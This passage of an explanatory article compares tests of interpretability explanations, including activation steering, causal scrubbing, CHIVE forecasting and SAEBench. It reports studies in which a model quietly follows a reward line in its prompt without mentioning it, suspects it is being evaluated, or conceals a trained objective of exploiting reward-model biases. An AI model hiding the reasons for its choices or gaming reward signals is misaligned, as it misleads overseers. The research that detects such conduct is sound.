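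1. Rewrite everything in the explanation that relates to the rhyme, so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" becomes "cheese".
2. Run the original explanation $z$ and the edited one $z'$ through the reconstructor $R$, and take the difference $\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$.
3. Rescale this difference and add it to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break, leaving every other position alone:

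   $h \rightarrow h + \alpha \|h\| \dfrac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$

4. Let the model write the second line.

At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

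Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried direct patching, which is a splice with an edited explanation. They replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the mouse text, scaled to the original activation's length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not be accurate enough.

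Steering also has an advantage over patching because the experimenter chooses the size of the edit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation and turns it by about 27 degrees if the two are at right angles. In Denamganaï's experiments on a Qwen NLA, changing one token of an explanation turned the reconstruction by only about 1.6 degrees. The mouse edit changed many more words and probably turned the reconstruction further. Even so, successful steering shows only that a large enough edit along a direction can affect the output, not that the direction had that much influence in the original run.

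The edited explanation also contained the word the model then wrote, so the vector may just have promoted "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd integer. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but it always gave an odd number when the line was absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the token that closed the line of code. They averaged the resulting difference in the reconstructed activation over five explanations and added it at that token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, and the model still always answered with a number.

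This edit included no instruction to choose an odd number, so the vector apparently changed something the choice depends on. The setting is fragile, though. The share of even answers varied with the reward's size and small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through the public API.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from the result that the explanation captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think it supports a weaker conclusion. The difference vector contains whatever the edit added, so the model may react as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. That would show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the original activation held a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a leaning towards even numbers.

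A random vector can't settle this, because it contains neither "reward" nor "penalty". A better control would edit false claims. Suppose an explanation of a poem about the sea wrongly mentions a rabbit. If changing the rabbit to a mouse makes the model write about mice as often as a similar edit to a true claim changes its output, then successful steering is no evidence for the original claim. Deleting the rabbit without adding a mouse would also help, because it injects much less new content.

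Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas question as the best available standard. When researchers suppressed the feature for Texas in Claude Haiku 3.5 and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Like splicing, this injects content, but the model had to get from California to Sacramento by itself. The experiment therefore tests a claim about what the model does with the state, as well as which state it represents. The features came from a transcoder, but the answer came from the original model, so a badly wrong account would probably have predicted an effect that failed to appear. However, each prompt takes a lot of human work.

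Researchers can also change the model's situation and check whether the explanations change to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for explanations saying that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read explanations of 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The share of flagged transcripts rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It stayed level or fell when they made the test prompts more realistic.

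This makes it unlikely that the NLA mentions evaluations at random. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that encodes benchmark formatting, or the artificiality of a prompt, would respond to the same changes. The test therefore can't distinguish a model's belief that it is being evaluated from a representation of something that evaluations have in common.

### Swapping activations between inputs

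Two other tests use real activations from other inputs, so nobody has to write a replacement. Suppose a small model continues "when Leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she", and the names Leo, Tom, Mia and Ann are equally common. A proposed explanation is that the activation at the name carries the person's gender to the later layers.

An interchange intervention runs the model on a base input and a source input, then replaces an activation in the base run with the corresponding one from the source run. If the base is Leo, the explanation predicts that the model will switch to "she" when the source is Mia and won't change when the source is Tom. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the operation for any causal model as setting chosen variables to the values they would have on the source input, then recomputing the variables that depend on them.

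Researchers can therefore make the same swap in the explanation, written as a small causal model $C$, and in the network $N$. If $Z$ is a variable in the explanation and $s$ is the place in the network where it is supposed to be, *PLOT* (2026) compares

$y_C = C\big(x_b;\, Z \leftarrow Z(x_s)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad y_N = N\big(x_b;\, s \leftarrow s(x_s)\big)$

where $x_b$ is the base input and $x_s$ the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it as a graded measure of faithfulness, since exact agreement under every intervention is a very strict standard. Because it tests an intermediate step, it bears on mechanistic faithfulness in a way that an ordinary splice doesn't.

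The accuracy needs a baseline, just as loss recovered does. The four names make 12 ordered pairs of different names. The explanation predicts that the pronoun will change for eight pairs and stay the same for the other four. If the model ignored the activation completely, the pronoun would never change, so the predictions would still be right for those four pairs and the accuracy would be 33%.

A clear disagreement refutes the proposed match between the explanation and the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example where the causal model gives "true" after a swap, but the corresponding swap in the network has a different effect.

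Causal scrubbing tests how well an interpretation explains a model's behaviour. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* because research on mechanisms had few ways to measure this. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an interpretation defines which activations one can resample without affecting the behaviour. Researchers resample all these activations and check whether the behaviour persists.

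In the pronoun example, suppose the model gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, for a loss of 0.105 nats. If the activation carries only gender, replacing Leo's activation with Tom's leaves the loss unchanged. A false explanation might be that the activation carries the length of the name to the later layers. All four names have three letters, so under this explanation any swap should also leave the loss unchanged. But half of the random swaps bring in the wrong gender, which raises the loss to 2.303 nats. The average loss over all random swaps is then 1.204 nats, so the explanation fails the test.

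When scrubbing, researchers also replace activations in the supposedly irrelevant parts of the network with activations from random inputs. Without this step, a false explanation can seem to pass, because swapping the activation at the name changes nothing if the model gets the gender from a different position. Replacing the activation at that position too would remove the real source of the pronoun and expose the mistake.

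But a false explanation can pass by being too specific. Suppose someone claims that the later layers use the person's exact identity to choose the pronoun. The test then allows only swaps between sentences about the same person, which don't change the pronoun whether or not identity matters. In the extreme case, an explanation that treats every input as different allows no swaps and gets a perfect score.

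Redwood Research scores explanations by the percentage of loss recovered, so these scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Swaps that raise the loss and swaps that lower it can cancel out in the average. Mixing activations from many inputs may also put the network in states it never normally reaches, so a true explanation could fail because the later layers can't handle the combination.

Both tests also need a hypothesis to start from. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong alignment between variables and network can miss real causal structure. One remedy, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the activation space to find the directions that best match a variable. But this search optimises the same agreement between network and explanation that the test measures. Researchers therefore need to check the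 result on new pairs of inputs and run the same search on a network that shouldn't contain the variable.

A good score may not identify a single explanation. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes candidate circuits with the same nodes but different connections between them. Counterfactual tests helped choose the nodes, but for one set of nodes, every version of the connections scored the same.

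Researchers could use these methods to test explainers more often. If "Arabic script" is a complete label for an SAE entry, swapping the entry's values between two Arabic passages should not change the model's predictions. For an NLA, researchers would swap activations whose explanations make the same claims. Two explanations rarely match exactly, so researchers would have to decide in advance which differences count.

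### Forecasting behaviour on altered prompts

An explanation that gives the real cause of a behaviour should help a reader predict what happens when that cause is absent. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system built to test this on behaviour that nobody had planted.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by claiming that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After an investigating agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

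CHIVE finds such cases automatically. It samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and has Claude Opus 4.6 flag surprising behaviour and run 5 to 15 experiments on it. Each experiment yields a possible test item, which is a claim that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, so the labels come from experiments rather than Claude's opinion about the cause.

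Another language model then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times per claim. The scores below give the chance that a random true claim received a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. They cover 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
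|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini much worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B, or when Opus could consult them more often or read more token positions.

The NLA's text usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only forecast improved the score by just 0.001, so nearly everything they contained was already available from the transcript.

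Sometimes the NLA's explanations misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor's probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Changing the default actually eliminated the behaviour.

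The same Gemma NLA did far better in the tests by Lek and colleagues, where a judge using its explanations nearly always identified the true continuation of a text. Their judge never sees the source text, but the CHIVE predictor does, so an explanation that is very informative for the judge may add nothing for the predictor.

The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that the explanations were false, because a true explanation that repeats the transcript doesn't help either. A forecasting test can catch a wrong cause that leads to wrong forecasts, but it can miss a wrong account of the internal steps if that account predicts the same behaviour.

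Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also doubt that NLAs are needed to come up with explanations. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour and both models, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the couplet, Opus 4.5 included planning every time, but researchers had already published the same finding about Haiku 3.5, so it may have been in Opus 4.5's training data.

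CHIVE is a stand-in for the cases that matter most, where nobody can run the altered prompt and a forecast is therefore useful. People use interpretability tools mainly in such cases. In an article on the results, Karvonen and colleagues say that most of the behaviours were fairly simple and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer representations. They still recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. A claim about a model's beliefs often implies a forecast too. For example, the claim that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have gone ahead had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate.

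### Planted objectives

When researchers have trained a hidden objective into a model, they know what an investigation should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective is to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate answers during training. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, while concealing why.

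An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with various tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, and an NLA also helped agents that could search all of it. SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration. They revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

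The NLA added nothing when agents could search only the pretraining data, because they found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model". NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of separate biases that agents found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it, but this change favours tools that read activations.

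The NLA's own training text didn't include the invented documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the model with the hidden objective, which had learned from those documents. When the verbalizer read an activation about chocolate, it might therefore have recalled the Oxford study even if the activation contained nothing about reward models. But pure recall should also have worked at a later layer, and NLAs trained there often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Earlier work with SAEs hadn't found features for reward-model bias at later layers either.

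An auditor may not care where the information came from, as long as it is right. But a successful audit is evidence only about the main finding, and the same explanations could contain many false sentences. A planted objective is probably easier to find than a natural cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that narrow training tends to leave traces of concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The causes in CHIVE, by contrast, were ordinary features of the prompt. Šekrst and Geld add that a production model has no planted answer to check against, so the test cannot be used where people most want it.

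### SAEBench's tasks

SAEBench, the benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, uses known answers about individual concepts. In it, Karvonen and colleagues call the curve that compares sparsity with reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating an SAE. In their extreme example, an SAE with unlimited entries, only one of which is active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, but it would only list the activations without explaining them.

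Of the eight measures in SAEBench, loss recovered comes from a splice. Three others examine the entries without changing the model:

- Sparse probing, or concept probing, checks whether a single entry can identify a concept.
- Automated interpretability has a language model describe an entry and then use the description to predict which texts activate it.
- The absorption test looks for gaps in what an entry responds to. An entry for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and ignore the rest, because a more specific entry has taken those over and using both would be less sparse.

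The absorption test catches an error that a splice would probably miss. The more specific entry supplies the missing direction, so the reconstruction stays good, but someone who trusted the label "starts with S" would be wrong about the exceptions.

The other four tests edit the code. The causal editing test transfers values between inputs to change a single fact. Another test suppresses entries linked to dangerous biology and checks whether the model loses this knowledge but keeps the rest. A third takes a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender, and checks whether setting a few gender entries to zero makes it more accurate. The last sets the entries for one category to zero and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

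Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that smaller portions of the dictionary are useful on their own, did slightly worse than other designs on the sparsity–reconstruction curve. But they did best on five of the eight measures, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. Someone who chose an SAE by its splice score would have picked a worse one for most of these purposes.

All of these tasks depend on concepts that researchers chose in advance, or on entries that a language model can describe, so they can't reveal errors about a concept that nobody thought to include. Simpler methods also beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so a high score shows that one SAE is better than another, but not necessarily that SAEs are the right tool.

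### Why the criteria disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses conflicting measures for a different kind of explanation, which accounts for one output by scoring parts of the input or selecting the most important parts. The paper puts eight measures into a common form and sorts them into three families. The first tests whether the importance scores predict changes in the output, the second whether disturbing the selected parts changes the output, and the third whether those parts are enough to support the output on their own.

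Two of the measures show how conflicts arise. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for its answer, $x^R$ is the input with only the selected parts and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without them, then

$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R), \quad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$

Lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness. Suppose a model rates the review "great acting, excellent script, never dull" as positive with a score of 0.9. The word "great" alone also gets 0.9, but removing it from the review leaves the score at 0.9, because "excellent" is still there. The word "never" alone gets only 0.5, but removing it leaves "dull" and lowers the score to 0.6. So "great" is the better explanation by sufficiency (0 compared with 0.4), while "never" is better by comprehensiveness (0.3 compared with 0).

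Neither result is a measurement error. Highlighting a word doesn't specify whether the word was necessary or sufficient for the model's output. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, and that an explanation's purpose must help determine what it claims.

Their main example is the notice in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the joint factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the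 notice. This counts against the method if the notice should help people fix their records, though it doesn't establish which method to use instead.

The analysis covers only tests that compare a fixed model's responses to different inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to splices, which intervene on the model itself. Part of the lesson still applies. A splice resembles a sufficiency test, because it keeps only what the explanation preserves and checks whether the output stays the same. Removing the features that an explanation names resembles a comprehensiveness test, and backup mechanisms can make the two tests give different results, just as "excellent" does. SAE labels are similarly ambiguous, since "Arabic script" could mean that an entry responds to Arabic or that it makes the model write Arabic. Researchers should therefore state which claim they are testing.

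The lesson doesn't cover every disagreement, however. All eight measures judge explanations by the model's outputs, while mechanistic faithfulness concerns the steps that produce them. These are different standards, and a test of one can't serve as a test of the other, whatever the explanation is for. NLA sentences also make more definite claims than highlighted words do. If an explanation wrongly describes a question about trademarks as one about copyright and its reconstruction score hardly changes, the score is a poor test of whether the sentence is true, rather than an alternative interpretation of faithfulness.

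### The tests compared

The table leaves out Jacobian matching, replacing only some of a model's layers, and changing individual claims in an NLA's text, because these methods refine the splice or the reconstruction score.

| Test | What researchers change | What they measure | False explanation it can catch | False explanation it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | The activation, which its reconstruction replaces | Loss increase or KL divergence | A code that lacks information the later layers need | False wording that yields a good reconstruction, or a wrong mechanism with the right outputs |
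| Editing the explanation | A claim in the explanation and, through it, the activation | Whether the output changes as predicted | A claim about something that doesn't affect the output | A false claim whose edit injects new content |
| Interchange intervention | One part of the network's state, using a second input | Agreement with the explanation's prediction | A wrong intermediate step | A wrong structure that predicts the same results |
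| Causal scrubbing | Everything the explanation treats as equivalent or irrelevant | Loss after the swaps | An explanation that omits something the model uses | An explanation that is too specific, or errors that cancel on average |
| Forecasting | The prompt | A reader's accuracy with and without the explanation | A wrong cause that leads to wrong forecasts | A wrong mechanism that leads to right forecasts |
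| Planted objective | The target model's training | Whether an auditor finds the objective | An account that overlooks or misidentifies the objective | False claims about anything else |
| SAEBench's concept tasks | Entries of the code, in some tasks | Performance on known concepts | A label with gaps, or an entry that mixes concepts | Errors about concepts that nobody included |
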